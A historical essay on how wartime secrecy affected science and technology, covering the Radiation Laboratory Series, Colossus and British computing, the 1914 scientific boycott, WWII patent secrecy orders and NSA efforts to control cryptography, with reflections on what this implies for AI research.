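Rabi proposed the books in the fall of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed almost over. The laboratory was temporary, and he worried that after it disbanded, only Bell Labs would still have the knowledge. The proposal was unpopular. During the German offensive that December, some staff confronted Rabi about spending time on books while soldiers were dying, and work on the plan stopped until the following spring.

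Permission to publish came from several authorities. Truman's *Executive Order 9568* (1945), signed on June 8, provided for a board to find scientific information worth releasing and advise Fred Vinson, the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion. The New York Times (1945) reported that Vinson would make recommendations to the War and Navy Departments. The public learned about radar in August from an official report, *Radar*, and from newspaper stories such as the New York Daily News' *The U.S. Gives Radar Secrets, 'Major Reason' of Victory* (1945), printed on the day the war ended.

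The technical volumes needed their own clearance. A joint committee of the Army, Navy and Army Air Forces first reviewed the outlines, either striking out doubtful topics or establishing that they were unclassified, and later checked the manuscripts against those decisions. Authors therefore knew what they could include before spending months writing, and Louis Ridenour, the editor-in-chief, reported very little trouble. A separate reviewer looked for careless statements about who had invented what and when, which might have weakened the government's patents. The censors did not stop the laboratory's official history by Henry Guerlac, but according to The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development*, it stayed unpublished after the war because some inventors feared for their patent rights.

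The laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, but OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep the publications office going for six more months, and about 250 of the staff stayed on to write and edit. McGraw-Hill published the 27 technical volumes of the Radiation Laboratory Series between 1947 and 1951, and the index in 1953. A few volumes describe whole systems for radar and navigation. Most cover one component or technique, such as magnetrons, antennas, receivers or amplifiers, and explain the theory, measurements and practical design. Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951) reported more than 16,000 pages and 150,000 copies sold. Under the contract, the publisher's copyright lasted only ten years and the royalties went to the Treasury.

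The historian Chris Bissell, quoted on an MIT page about the Series, sees it partly as a political statement that America would lead the world in science after the war. Not all of the wartime radar research was released. Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, an 800-person offshoot that worked on jamming enemy radar, never released significant details of its results.

This was still one of the most generous releases of wartime research on record, but it was slow. The volume on magnetrons came out in 1948, eight years after Randall and Boot's invention. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. With the same delay, other developers would not have read about it until 2025.

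### Memory, magnetic resonance and crystals

Several important results from radar reached open science and industry before the books did.

Radar operators had trouble picking out a moving aircraft among echoes from hills and buildings. To solve this, engineers stored the echoes from one pulse and subtracted them from the echoes of the next, so that anything stationary cancelled out. One way to store them was a mercury delay line, a tube of mercury with a crystal at each end. One crystal turned the electrical signal into sound, which crossed the mercury slowly, and the other turned it back into electricity. J. Presper Eckert, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, had worked on delay lines under a contract from the Radiation Laboratory. He realized that pulses leaving the tube could be fed back in to circulate indefinitely, so the tube could serve as a computer's memory. His group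 planned a computer called EDVAC around this idea in 1944 and 1945, and the EDSAC at Cambridge University was running with mercury memory by 1949.

In nuclear magnetic resonance, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves of a particular frequency. Chemists now use it to determine molecular structure, and hospitals use it for scanning. Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound first detected it in solid matter in December 1945, using a borrowed magnet at Harvard and what they had learned from radar about finding weak signals. All three were writing for the Series at the time. Torrey and Pound each had a volume on receiver components, and Knight's *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (2013), a list of chapters and authors, credits Purcell with the chapter on the basic radar equation. Felix Bloch's group at Stanford found the effect independently that winter. Bloch had spent much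 of the war at the Harvard jamming laboratory, which never published its main results.

Semiconductor research followed a similar course. Radar receivers needed crystal rectifiers, small pieces of silicon or germanium touched by a fine wire, which let current through mainly in one direction and can detect very faint microwaves. Torrey coordinated research on these crystals at several institutions, including Purdue, where physicists developed germanium that could withstand high reverse voltages. Scientists and engineers learned to melt and etch the two materials, and to dope them by adding traces of impurities that change how they conduct. Bell Labs, a major radar contractor throughout the war, drew on this experience to build the first transistor out of germanium in December 1947. Torrey's volume, *Crystal Rectifiers*, appeared in 1948.

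In each case the people who made the discovery had taken part in the wartime work or been close to it, so they did not need the books. The Series mattered more to people outside it. *Theory of Servomechanisms*, on machines that use feedback to correct their own motion, became a standard text for a generation of control engineers. The books also reached small companies and universities that had no laboratory veterans to hire, though it is much harder to trace how much those readers built with them.

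### Gross and Sampat's study

Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) is the best attempt to measure the long-run effect of the war research. It is an economic study of everything OSRD funded, much of it radar, and it concludes that the wartime program helped technology clusters take off across the country, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s. The main figures below come from a summary of an early draft, NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

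Gross and Sampat used archival records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, and of the inventions and papers that came out of them. They matched these to all US patents and to patents abroad. They compared patenting before and after the war between technologies that got a lot of OSRD support and those that got less, between the United States and other Allied countries, and between US counties with large and small shares of the funding.

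By 1970, US patenting in the technologies OSRD had focused on was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. In the most heavily funded counties and technologies, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its prewar level when the war ended, then began a long rise. A doubling of local OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

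OSRD gave contracts to places that were already good at the work, and the later growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same fields before the war. Some of them might have grown faster even without the contracts. The comparison with Britain and France is hard to interpret because the war damaged both countries far more than the United States. Cold War military spending also went to some of the same places, including MIT, where Lincoln Laboratory took up radar again in the early 1950s. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since they miss discoveries that people published but did not patent.

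ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a think tank's notice of the study, attributes the innovation to the spending. The study's comparisons between counties cannot really show that, because the money, the trained people and the new knowledge arrived in the same counties. They are especially bad at detecting the effect of publications. Anyone could buy the Series in any county, or in London, so any good it did everywhere drops out when one place is compared with another, and the study could find a large local effect however useful the books were.

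The dip in patenting after 1945 is some evidence that wartime money alone did not cause the later growth, which began only after the contracts had ended. The people, equipment and knowledge remained, and new military money soon followed. The early history of computer memory, magnetic resonance and the transistor suggests that the people mattered most. Most of the laboratory's staff returned to universities, where they could use and teach much of what they knew. Britain denied that freedom for decades to the builders of Colossus, its code-breaking computer.

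## Bletchley Park and the British computer industry

Bletchley Park, a country house about fifty miles north of London, was the center of British codebreaking in the Second World War. Its staff used ten electronic machines called Colossus to help read messages between Hitler's headquarters and his army commanders. The government kept the machines secret for about thirty years. Most of the evidence is against the common belief that this secrecy cost Britain its computer industry. *Britain must not repeat the treatment of Tommy Flowers* (Richards, 2026), a newspaper column about AI, repeats that belief, arguing that Britain silenced the engineer who built Colossus while the United States shared comparable technology and built an industry on it.

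### How Colossus worked

The German army sent its most important messages by teleprinter, a typewriter that turns each letter into five on-or-off pulses. A cipher machine made by the Lorenz company scrambled these pulses by adding a second stream, generated by twelve turning wheels. A receiving machine with its wheels in the same starting positions generated the same stream and removed it. To read a message, the British needed to know the pattern on each wheel and the wheels' starting positions, which changed with every message.

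In November 1942 the mathematician William Tutte found a way to find the wheels' starting positions by counting. Five of the wheels moved forward at every letter, but another five sometimes all stood still. Because of these pauses, the changes from one letter to the next in the scrambled text matched the changes made by the first five wheels slightly more often than they would have by chance. Copeland's *Colossus Origins and Originators* (2004) explains the procedure. The codebreakers took two of the first five wheels, which had 41 and 31 positions, compared their output with the message at each of the 1,271 possible pairs of starting positions, and chose the pair with the most matches. They then did much the same for the other three. Testing all five wheels together would have meant trying about 22 million combinations.

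Nobody could do this by hand quickly enough. The first machine for the job, nicknamed Heath Robinson, read the message and the wheel patterns from two paper tapes, which were hard to keep in step. Thomas Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill in London, proposed generating the wheel patterns electronically, so that only the message needed a tape. Flowers (1983), in *The Design of Colossus*, recalled that people doubted a machine with so many valves (vacuum tubes used as fast switches) could be reliable. He knew from the telephone network that valves rarely failed if left in place and switched on.

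Colossus read 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, testing a 5,000-character message at all 1,271 wheel positions took a little over twenty minutes, and later versions tested five positions at once. The first machine had about 1,600 valves and finished its first job at Bletchley on February 5, 1944. By March it was handling around 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Heath Robinson (Haigh and Priestley, 2020, *Contextualizing Colossus*). Staff still had to find the positions of the remaining wheels by hand and decipher the message on a separate machine.

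### Thirty years of silence

Very few people knew what Colossus was. Randell's *The COLOSSUS* (1980), a history based on interviews with the machine's builders and users, reports that Flowers's division head did not know about the work for Bletchley. Flowers's team at first drew circuit diagrams freehand because they were not allowed to use the drawing office. They also divided the machine into panels so small that the people wiring them could not work out what the circuits did.

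Compartmentalization wasted effort here too. Before Colossus, Flowers had helped with a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by sound. He was cleared to know about radar and knew it would probably make the device obsolete before it was finished, but he could not tell the others working on it. Secrecy between allies also wasted money. Bell Labs built a million-dollar machine to attack Enigma, another German cipher, but Haigh and Priestley report that it accomplished little because the British had refused to share their methods during its design. The next American machine succeeded after the two countries agreed to share.

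When the war ended, Max Newman, the mathematician who ran the section that used Colossus, proposed keeping two complete machines. He wanted to break up the other eight and save their counters and tape readers for new computing laboratories. His superiors agreed. The two machines went to GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, and one probably stayed in use until about 1961.

The silence ended gradually. Jack Good, a Bletchley veteran, published a one-paragraph summary of Colossus in 1970. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, quoted it in a 1972 article, the only paper on the subject that he says he "dared to publish" without official permission. He also asked the government to release the records. The Prime Minister's office refused, but assured him that a secret official history would be written.

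In 1974 Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*, which told a wide readership that Britain had read German ciphers but mentioned computers only in passing. In October 1975 the government released captioned photographs of Colossus and let Randell interview the people who had built it. Officials still asked him not to imply that the machine was for codebreaking, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. He presented his findings in June 1976 at a conference in Los Alamos. According to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, the audience included John Mauchly, one of the two chief designers of the American machine that most people then considered the first electronic computer.

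### What the secrecy prevented

That American machine was ENIAC, an electronic calculator with about 18,000 valves that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army. In September 1945 Flowers and his colleague William Chandler visited the United States, where they saw ENIAC and met its designers. The Americans also told them about plans for EDVAC, the computer with mercury memory. Flowers and Chandler could not reveal that they had already built large electronic machines and run them for more than a year.

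The Army announced ENIAC to the press in February 1946, and that summer the University of Pennsylvania gave a course of lectures on EDVAC. EDVAC was to be a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data so users can give it a new task without rewiring it. Engineers in many countries, including Britain, therefore learned to design computers from American work. If Britain had made Colossus public in 1945, British engineers would presumably have had more influence and certainly more credit.

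The usual evidence for greater damage is Flowers's treatment after the war. He received an MBE, a British honor, and an award of £1,000, but no public credit for Colossus until the 1970s. Shirley, in *Dame Stephanie Shirley's personal tribute to Tommy Flowers*, tells a well-known story in which a bank refused him money to develop his ideas. In many versions he could not answer the bank's doubts because he was forbidden to mention that he had already built such a machine. Haigh (2025), in *Tommy Flowers*, calls the version involving the Bank of England "utterly absurd", partly because a central bank doesn't make small business loans. Haigh adds that after the war Flowers's group had a contract to build a computer for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government research center, and withdrew from it to work on telephone exchanges. Flowers wrote in 1983 that exchanges had interested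 him more than computers. Secrecy delayed his recognition, but it doesn't seem to have kept him out of computing.

Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has written extensively on Colossus, suggested in a 2013 book that if Newman, Flowers and the mathematician Alan Turing had been free to adapt the machines for science, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived at least a decade earlier. Haigh and Priestley reject this, because much of the electronics in Colossus imitated the wheels of one German cipher machine. Good recalled that a colleague had shown how to make Colossus multiply, but that this took too much rewiring to be worthwhile. Haigh and Priestley are more convincing, because Newman, who was about to start a computing laboratory himself, judged in June 1945 that the machines would be useful to such laboratories mainly as a source of parts.

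The most useful fact the government hid was probably that thousands of valves could work together reliably. ENIAC's unveiling made this public less than six months after the war ended, so British engineers did not have to wait until 1975 to learn it, though an earlier announcement might have helped them a little.

### Where Bletchley's people went

Newman became a professor at Manchester University in October 1945 and took Good and another colleague, David Rees, with him. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who was very influential in early British computing, was apparently invited to see the Colossus machines so that he would support Newman's plans. The Royal Society gave Newman a grant for a computing laboratory in July 1946, and that summer he sent Rees to the lectures in Pennsylvania.

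Turing went to NPL and designed a stored-program computer called the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). The memorandum asking NPL's executive committee to approve it did not mention his war work, but said that Sir Edward Travis "of the Foreign Office" would support the project. Travis had run Bletchley Park. Officials who knew about the secret work could use that knowledge to help former colleagues without publishing anything.

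| Machine | First ran or entered use | Where the people and the design came from |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Baby | June 1948 | Newman set up the laboratory; Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, who built the machine, came from radar |
| EDSAC, Cambridge University | May 1949 | Maurice Wilkes, who led the work, had attended the lectures in Pennsylvania |
| Pilot ACE, NPL | 1950 | A smaller version of Turing's design, finished after he had left |
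| Ferranti Mark 1 | 1951 | A commercial version of the Manchester computer; Turing wrote the first Manchester programming manual |
| LEO, built by the catering company J. Lyons | 1951 | Based on EDSAC |
| MOSAIC, Dollis Hill | about 1953 | Chandler and Allen Coombs, both Colossus engineers, working from an early ACE design |

Secrecy did not shut Britain out of computing. The Baby was the first electronic stored-program computer to run a program, and the Ferranti Mark 1 was among the first commercially available computers. Copeland notes that DEUCE, a commercial descendant of ACE, was a mainstay of the young British industry and remained in use until about 1970.

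But judging by the machines, experience with Colossus doesn't seem to have been decisive either. Cambridge did well without drawing on it, and the two Colossus engineers who stayed at Dollis Hill were the last to finish their machine, though their team was small and had a specialized radar job to do. Williams and Kilburn learned the principles of the stored program from Newman, but the plan he passed on was American, and their own background in radar helped them build the memory. Lavington (1980), in *Early British Computers*, notes that by the mid-1940s several groups in Britain, the United States and Germany already understood the basic idea.

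Flowers told Randell that the war work had given engineers a feel for electronic logic. When they heard about stored-program computers, he said, "we were able to go right ahead with their development." By this account, Colossus veterans brought practical skill and confidence, while much of the design came from openly available American work. Randell concluded that Colossus was an important source of the early vitality of British computing. That may somewhat overstate its role, given what Cambridge achieved, but it is a reasonable view of Manchester.

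Other Bletchley ideas reached the outside world. Turing had developed a statistical method for deciding when enough evidence has accumulated, which Abraham Wald discovered independently in the United States and published as sequential analysis. Donald Michie, a young codebreaker who had discussed chess-playing machines with Turing, later became a professor of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. Gordon Welchman, a senior figure in the attack on Enigma, emigrated and taught the first course on digital computers in MIT's electrical engineering department.

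### Why the industry declined

British companies fell behind during the 1950s and 1960s, when anyone could read about stored-program computers. By 1968 mergers, the last backed by government money, had combined most of the remaining industry into one company, International Computers Limited (ICL). The Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL in 1990. Secrecy about a special-purpose machine from 1944 is unlikely to have been the main cause of a decline that came so much later, and there are several more likely causes.

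American companies had a far larger home market and a far richer military customer. In the 1950s IBM built dozens of very large computers for the US air defense system. A closer comparison with Colossus is Atlas, a secret computer built under a US Navy contract by Engineering Research Associates, a company that some of the Navy's codebreakers helped found. Randell reports that Atlas was delivered in 1950 and that the company then sold a commercial version. The United States had been secretive too, and its wartime codebreaking machines were still partly classified when Randell wrote, but it kept paying outside companies for new machines and let at least one of them sell a version to the public.

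The British government ordered the first Ferranti Mark 1 in 1948, but it never spent nearly as much as the American government. Its later policy of merging companies into one national champion did not rescue the industry. The British Tabulating Machine Company, which later became part of ICL, had gained plenty of experience from secretly building the machines Bletchley used to break Enigma. It had also built its business selling punched-card equipment under license from the company that became IBM. Its later difficulties probably had more to do with competing against IBM than with keeping its wartime work secret.

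The historian Mar Hicks emphasizes staffing. By the end of the war, more than 250 women were operating Colossus and related machines. According to a summary of Hicks's book *Programmed Inequality* (2017) by the software company Cadence, the United States took the lead because Britain pushed most of its women out of computing after the war. This explanation fits the timing better than secrecy does, since a growing industry needs many trained operators and programmers. But American employers favored men too, so discrimination alone probably can't explain why the United States pulled ahead of Britain. French and German manufacturers also lost ground to IBM in the 1960s, although they had no equivalent of Colossus to keep secret. Market size and military orders can explain this wider pattern, so they probably deserve the most weight.

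Secrecy may still have made British investors and officials more timid, because they didn't know what Dollis Hill had achieved in 1944. Nobody can measure that effect, but it was probably small compared with the others, since ENIAC and the Baby soon gave investors public reasons for confidence.

Bletchley's scientists could pass on what they had learned even though their papers remained secret, because the government let most of them return to universities and laboratories, where they could use their skills without describing their wartime work. Knowledge of public-key cryptography, which GCHQ secretly invented in the 1970s, did not spread this way, and outside researchers had to discover it again. The British also had access to the computer designs they needed because a friendly country, the United States, published them. If the United States and China both classified AI research during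 a war and kept their researchers in secret projects for years, people elsewhere might have neither returning scientists nor published designs to learn from.

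## Two measured cases: the scientific break of 1914 and wartime patent secrecy

Historians can often identify the facts that wartime secrecy hid, but estimating how much research it prevented is much harder. Two economic studies come closer. One follows thousands of scientists through the First World War and the boycott after it, and the other follows thousands of American inventions that the government kept secret in the Second World War. Both found losses for people who were cut off from others' work, but neither shows how much total output fell.

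### The boycott of German science

Science was unusually international before 1914, and German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. According to *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, the manifesto was partly responsible for the hostility that French and Belgian scientists felt for years afterwards. *Nationalism and internationalism in science* (2010) reports that several German physicists declared in 1915 that they would not resume relations with England for the foreseeable future.

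In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the break partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journal issues when they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Large international congresses almost stopped, falling from 443 between 1900 and 1914 to seven between 1915 and 1918.

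As the war ended, Allied scientists made the separation official by resolving to leave the existing international associations and found new ones without the enemy (*The Impact Of World War I On Relativity*, 2018). The new International Research Council shut out Germany and its former allies, and in 1922 its Allied majority rejected a proposal from neutral scientists to admit these countries. Organizers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half in 1924 and 1925. The Solvay Conferences in Brussels, which *The Local versus the Global in the History of Relativity* (2020) counts among the most prominent examples of prewar internationalism, invited no German in 1921 or 1924 except Albert Einstein. He declined the 1924 invitation because his German colleagues were not invited, and Niels Bohr, a Dane, apparently stayed away for the same reason. The council ended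 the boycott in June 1926.

Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals and looked at references to work from the previous five years. After 1914 the share of references to the opposing camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share going to the author's own country, which they describe as a drop of about 85%. That percentage overstates the fall in the opposing camp's share because it is based on the gap between the two shares. When an American author replaces a German reference with an American one, the German share falls and the American share rises, so the gap changes by twice as much as either share. The same calculation gives a drop of 131% for the most-cited research, though a share cannot fall by more than 100%. Based on the published estimates, the opposing camp's share itself probably fell by about half.

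Scientists probably cited fewer new enemy papers mostly because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite them, since they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers about as much as before. Scientists in neutral countries did not cut their citations to the warring camps, but their continued access to both sides was not enough to keep the camps connected.

### Biochemists and biologists

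To find out whether this affected productivity, Iaria and colleagues used prewar references to measure how much scientists in each field and country relied on frontier research from home, from countries on the same side and from the opposing camp. They defined the frontier as the top 1% of papers in a field by citations received up to the present day. American biochemists took 32% of their frontier references from what became the opposing camp, mainly Germany, while American biologists took 6%. Both groups were in the same country during the war, so if losing access did harm, the biochemists' output should have fallen relative to the biologists'.

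The full comparison followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, all of whom had posts by 1914. The table gives the estimates for the American example. A standard deviation measures how much scientists in a field typically differ from one another.

| Yearly output per scientist | US biochemists after 1914, relative to US biologists | Main difficulty with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the 160 journals | 0.15 fewer, a fall of about a third | It ignores how good the papers were |
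| Papers that led to a Nobel nomination | Chance lower by 0.001, about equal to the whole prewar chance | Only 234 scientists in the sample had a nomination |
| New scientific words in paper titles | 0.07 standard deviations fewer | A new word need not be a new idea |
| Uses of those words in US patents 15 to 30 years later | 0.05 standard deviations fewer | A few words account for much of the total |

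The patent measure follows new words from the titles of scientific papers into patents, so it can trace an idea into technology even when the patent cites no scientific paper. "Magnetron," for example, entered the data in 1923 in the title of an American physicist's paper and later appeared 9,538 times in patents. Most scientists in the sample never introduced a new word at all. Because the measure was so lopsided, Iaria and colleagues capped extreme values.

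The Nobel result is the least secure. Iaria and colleagues conclude that the break "effectively wiped out" the chance of nomination-worthy work in the most exposed fields, but they round both the drop and the starting chance to 0.001, so the chance could have fallen by much less than 100 percent. Nominations also depend on the nominators, and *Nationalism and internationalism in science* reports that Allied nominators put forward almost nobody from Germany or Austria between 1916 and 1920. This would distort the comparison if scientists in the exposed fields had relied more than others on foreign nominators.

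The fall in papers is more convincing. It remained when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for war deaths and for combat on a country's own soil. They also matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found that the exposed scientists had not died at a higher rate. Per reference, losing access to the top 1% of research reduced the number of papers about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%.

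Two results remain puzzling. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side also seem to have lost output, about half as much as the exposed scientists, and the main estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal losses in both groups. The exposed scientists also had not caught up by 1930, although German journals were arriving at Harvard almost normally by 1927. The missing years may have done lasting damage to their careers, or something else may have been going wrong in those fields.

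The study cannot give a figure for total output because it compares scientists with one another and removes any change that affected all of them in the same year. Research did shrink overall, and *The Impact of World War I on Relativity* (2017) notes that the volumes of *Nature* for 1915 to 1919 are conspicuously thin. But armies had drafted students and governments had redirected laboratories, so nobody can tell how much of the shrinkage came from lost scientific exchange. Some of the biochemists' relative decline might even reflect a gain for biologists, if students and money moved to fields that could still get their journals. I think a net loss is probably the simpler reading, but its size is unknown.

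The boycott did not prevent great work. German and Austrian physicists helped create quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, while the boycott was still formally in force. Germany did leading research in physics itself, and scientists from neutral countries also visited. Niels Bohr, a Dane, lectured on atomic structure at Göttingen in 1922, and the young Werner Heisenberg attended.

### Eleven thousand secret patent applications

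*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines inventions that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret. The secrecy program began in July 1940, when Congress let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders on applications whose disclosure might harm national defense. Patent examiners passed likely cases to reviewers from the military and the war agencies, and a recommendation from any one reviewer was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal, got no patent while the order lasted and, under a 1941 amendment, risked two years in prison for disclosure. They could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later.

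By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications. They were far more common in sensitive fields, and in the peak year they covered 61% of the radar applications that eventually became patents. On November 30, 1945, the office canceled almost all of them at once. Fewer than 800 remained at year's end, mostly on nuclear energy.

A direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would make secrecy look beneficial, because the reviewers had picked out important inventions, which later received over 50% more citations than typical patents from the same field and year. Gross avoided this problem by using the mass cancellation, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Gross measured the citation gap between secret and ordinary patents for each filing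 year and checked whether the secret ones did worse when they had been secret for longer.

Relative to ordinary patents, secret patents filed in 1940 were cited less than those filed in 1945, but only among companies and inventors without OSRD contracts. In this group, the 1940 secret patents were 6.5 percentage points less likely than ordinary ones ever to receive a citation, while the 1945 ones were about 6 points more likely. The 1945 patents also received roughly 1.7 times as many citations as the 1940 patents, relative to ordinary patents. There was no detectable effect among OSRD contractors or in the two groups combined. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no similar pattern, which is some evidence that the reviewers had not just become choosier over time.

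Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited long-secret and briefly secret patents about equally, so Gross concludes that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause the ideas to be permanently forgotten. However, the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, which leaves the citation data incomplete for the years that matter most. Gross therefore also traced new words from patent titles into later titles and found a similar delay, but fewer than a hundred of those words came from secret patents.

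### Firms that moved away

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross looked at firms that had patented in a field before the war and had received at least one order in it. A firm whose wartime applications in the field were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any secret applications, after allowing for their prewar records. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the difference in 1946–50 was 67 points. Gross found no clear effect for OSRD contractors.

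Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks that many did change their research, because the small companies reacted most, and large companies are usually best able to protect inventions as trade secrets. That inference is sensible, but patent records alone cannot confirm it.

This was a change in who did the work, but possibly not in how much got done. Patenting in the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948 that demobilization could explain. Gross accepts that the effect on total invention may have been limited, and that nobody can settle the question without a clean comparison group. Contractors and large companies could have taken over much of the work that small firms stopped doing, but the small firms were still harmed.

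### Whether the orders kept secrets

The orders seem to have kept the inventions from the general public. Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. Of the 45 terms from secret patents, none was in the 1944 catalog and one was in the 1946 catalog, compared with about a tenth of the other terms. By 1955 the two groups appeared at similar rates. The counts for secret patents are very small, and Gross could not tell whether Du Pont had held back its own products or had been unable to sell other firms' inventions.

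A much larger search, of the books Google has scanned, gave a similar result. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in print than words from other new patents. In 1945 the use of words from the secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. The full texts of other patents show the same jump.

Gross takes this as evidence that the orders worked. They probably helped, but other restrictions ended at about the same time. The government told the public about radar and the atomic bomb in August 1945, three months before it canceled the secrecy orders, and writers would have started using the new vocabulary regardless of what the Patent Office did. Word counts from American books also don't measure what foreign governments knew, because they don't capture secret reports like those Klaus Fuchs sent to Moscow.

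### How far this carries over to machine learning

The two studies describe different kinds of closure, and a war over AI could bring either. After 1914, scientists in each camp kept publishing and mainly lost access to the other camp's work. Today an American preprint can reach a reader in Beijing within days, and a conference boycott would not change that unless governments also blocked the websites or authors stopped posting. The 1914 estimates therefore probably overstate the effect of a ban on meetings alone, but they may understate the effect of classification, which would also keep research from the authors' own compatriots.

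Delays as long as these would matter more in machine learning. An application filed in 1940 and ordered secret took about two and a half years longer than normal to become a patent. DeepSeek needed a few months to reproduce OpenAI's advance in reasoning models, so two and a half years would cover several rounds of imitation and improvement. But a field that moves this quickly may also rediscover hidden methods quickly, at least in laboratories with enough chips.

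Frontier companies already keep many of their best methods private, so they would probably lose less from the closing of the open literature than American biochemists lost from the 1914 break. But Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% of papers with a century of hindsight. A wartime official, or a company deciding what it can safely publish, would have to guess which papers matter most, and some public papers that look minor now will turn out to be important.

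Gross's contrast between contractors and outsiders probably applies best to AI, because it does not depend on how fast journals or preprints circulate. OSRD contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers. Companies inside a wartime AI project would presumably have similar advantages over the startups and universities outside it. Gross also notes that established firms can gain from compulsory secrecy if it holds back their rivals.

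Most of the papers lost in the 1914 break would have come from scientists who had been more productive than average before the war. A government today could shield many such people by recruiting them into the secret project, as the United States did with its physicists in the 1940s. But it would probably miss students and newcomers, who have not yet published anything that would bring them to its attention.

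## Cryptography and the NSA, from the 1970s to December 2026

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is probably the best-documented case of a government trying to control an academic science in peacetime. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its contractors did nearly all serious American research on it. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications. When university researchers entered the field, the agency and its allies in government tried to restrict their work through secrecy orders, research funding, prepublication review and export controls. Most of these efforts had failed by 2000. In December 2026, however, Reuters reported that three AI companies had stopped codebreaking research at the NSA's request.

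### The two inventions of public-key cryptography

In older ciphers, the same secret key scrambles a message and unscrambles it, so two people must share a key before they can communicate securely. Delivering keys to thousands of users was slow and expensive. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began to wonder whether it was necessary. He had read a wartime Bell Labs report about a telephone scrambler in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it from what arrived, so the speaker needed no secret. In a classified paper of January 1970, Ellis showed that this could in principle work for digital messages too, but he had no practical method.

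Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them private and announces their product. With the primes 3 and 11, for example, the product is 33, and the public instruction might be to cube the message and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The message 4 becomes 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out that raising 31 to the seventh power, and again keeping the remainder, gives back 4. When the primes have hundreds of digits, no published method can recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

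Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Each raises a public number to a private power, divides by a public prime, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own private power and again takes the remainder after dividing by the prime. Both get the same answer because the order of the powers makes no difference, but an eavesdropper has neither private power.

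Researchers outside government rediscovered all of this without knowing that GCHQ had it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and the key exchange in November 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, which became known as RSA, after their initials. In the fall of 1974, less than five years after Ellis's paper, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had proposed a cruder way of agreeing on keys in public as a course project.

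GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then RSA was protecting credit card numbers on the web. GCHQ seems to have made little use of its head start, partly because the calculations were demanding for early-1970s hardware. The outsiders had a stronger reason to develop the idea because they were trying to let strangers communicate privately over computer networks.

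### Letters, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at its upcoming conference at Cornell University, or mailing them abroad, might violate weapons export rules. He signed as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but journalists soon found out. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

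Even so, the letter led the MIT group to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present two papers himself in place of his students, because the university could more easily defend a professor. The conference went ahead and the government prosecuted nobody.

In April 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders against two inventors. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device, and Carl Nicolai of Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler with three partners. The orders were issued under a successor to the law that had silenced thousands of inventors during the Second World War. Both men went to the newspapers, and Davida's chancellor protested publicly. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that October. Most wartime inventors had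 presumably accepted their orders as part of the war effort, but the NSA could not count on that cooperation in 1978.

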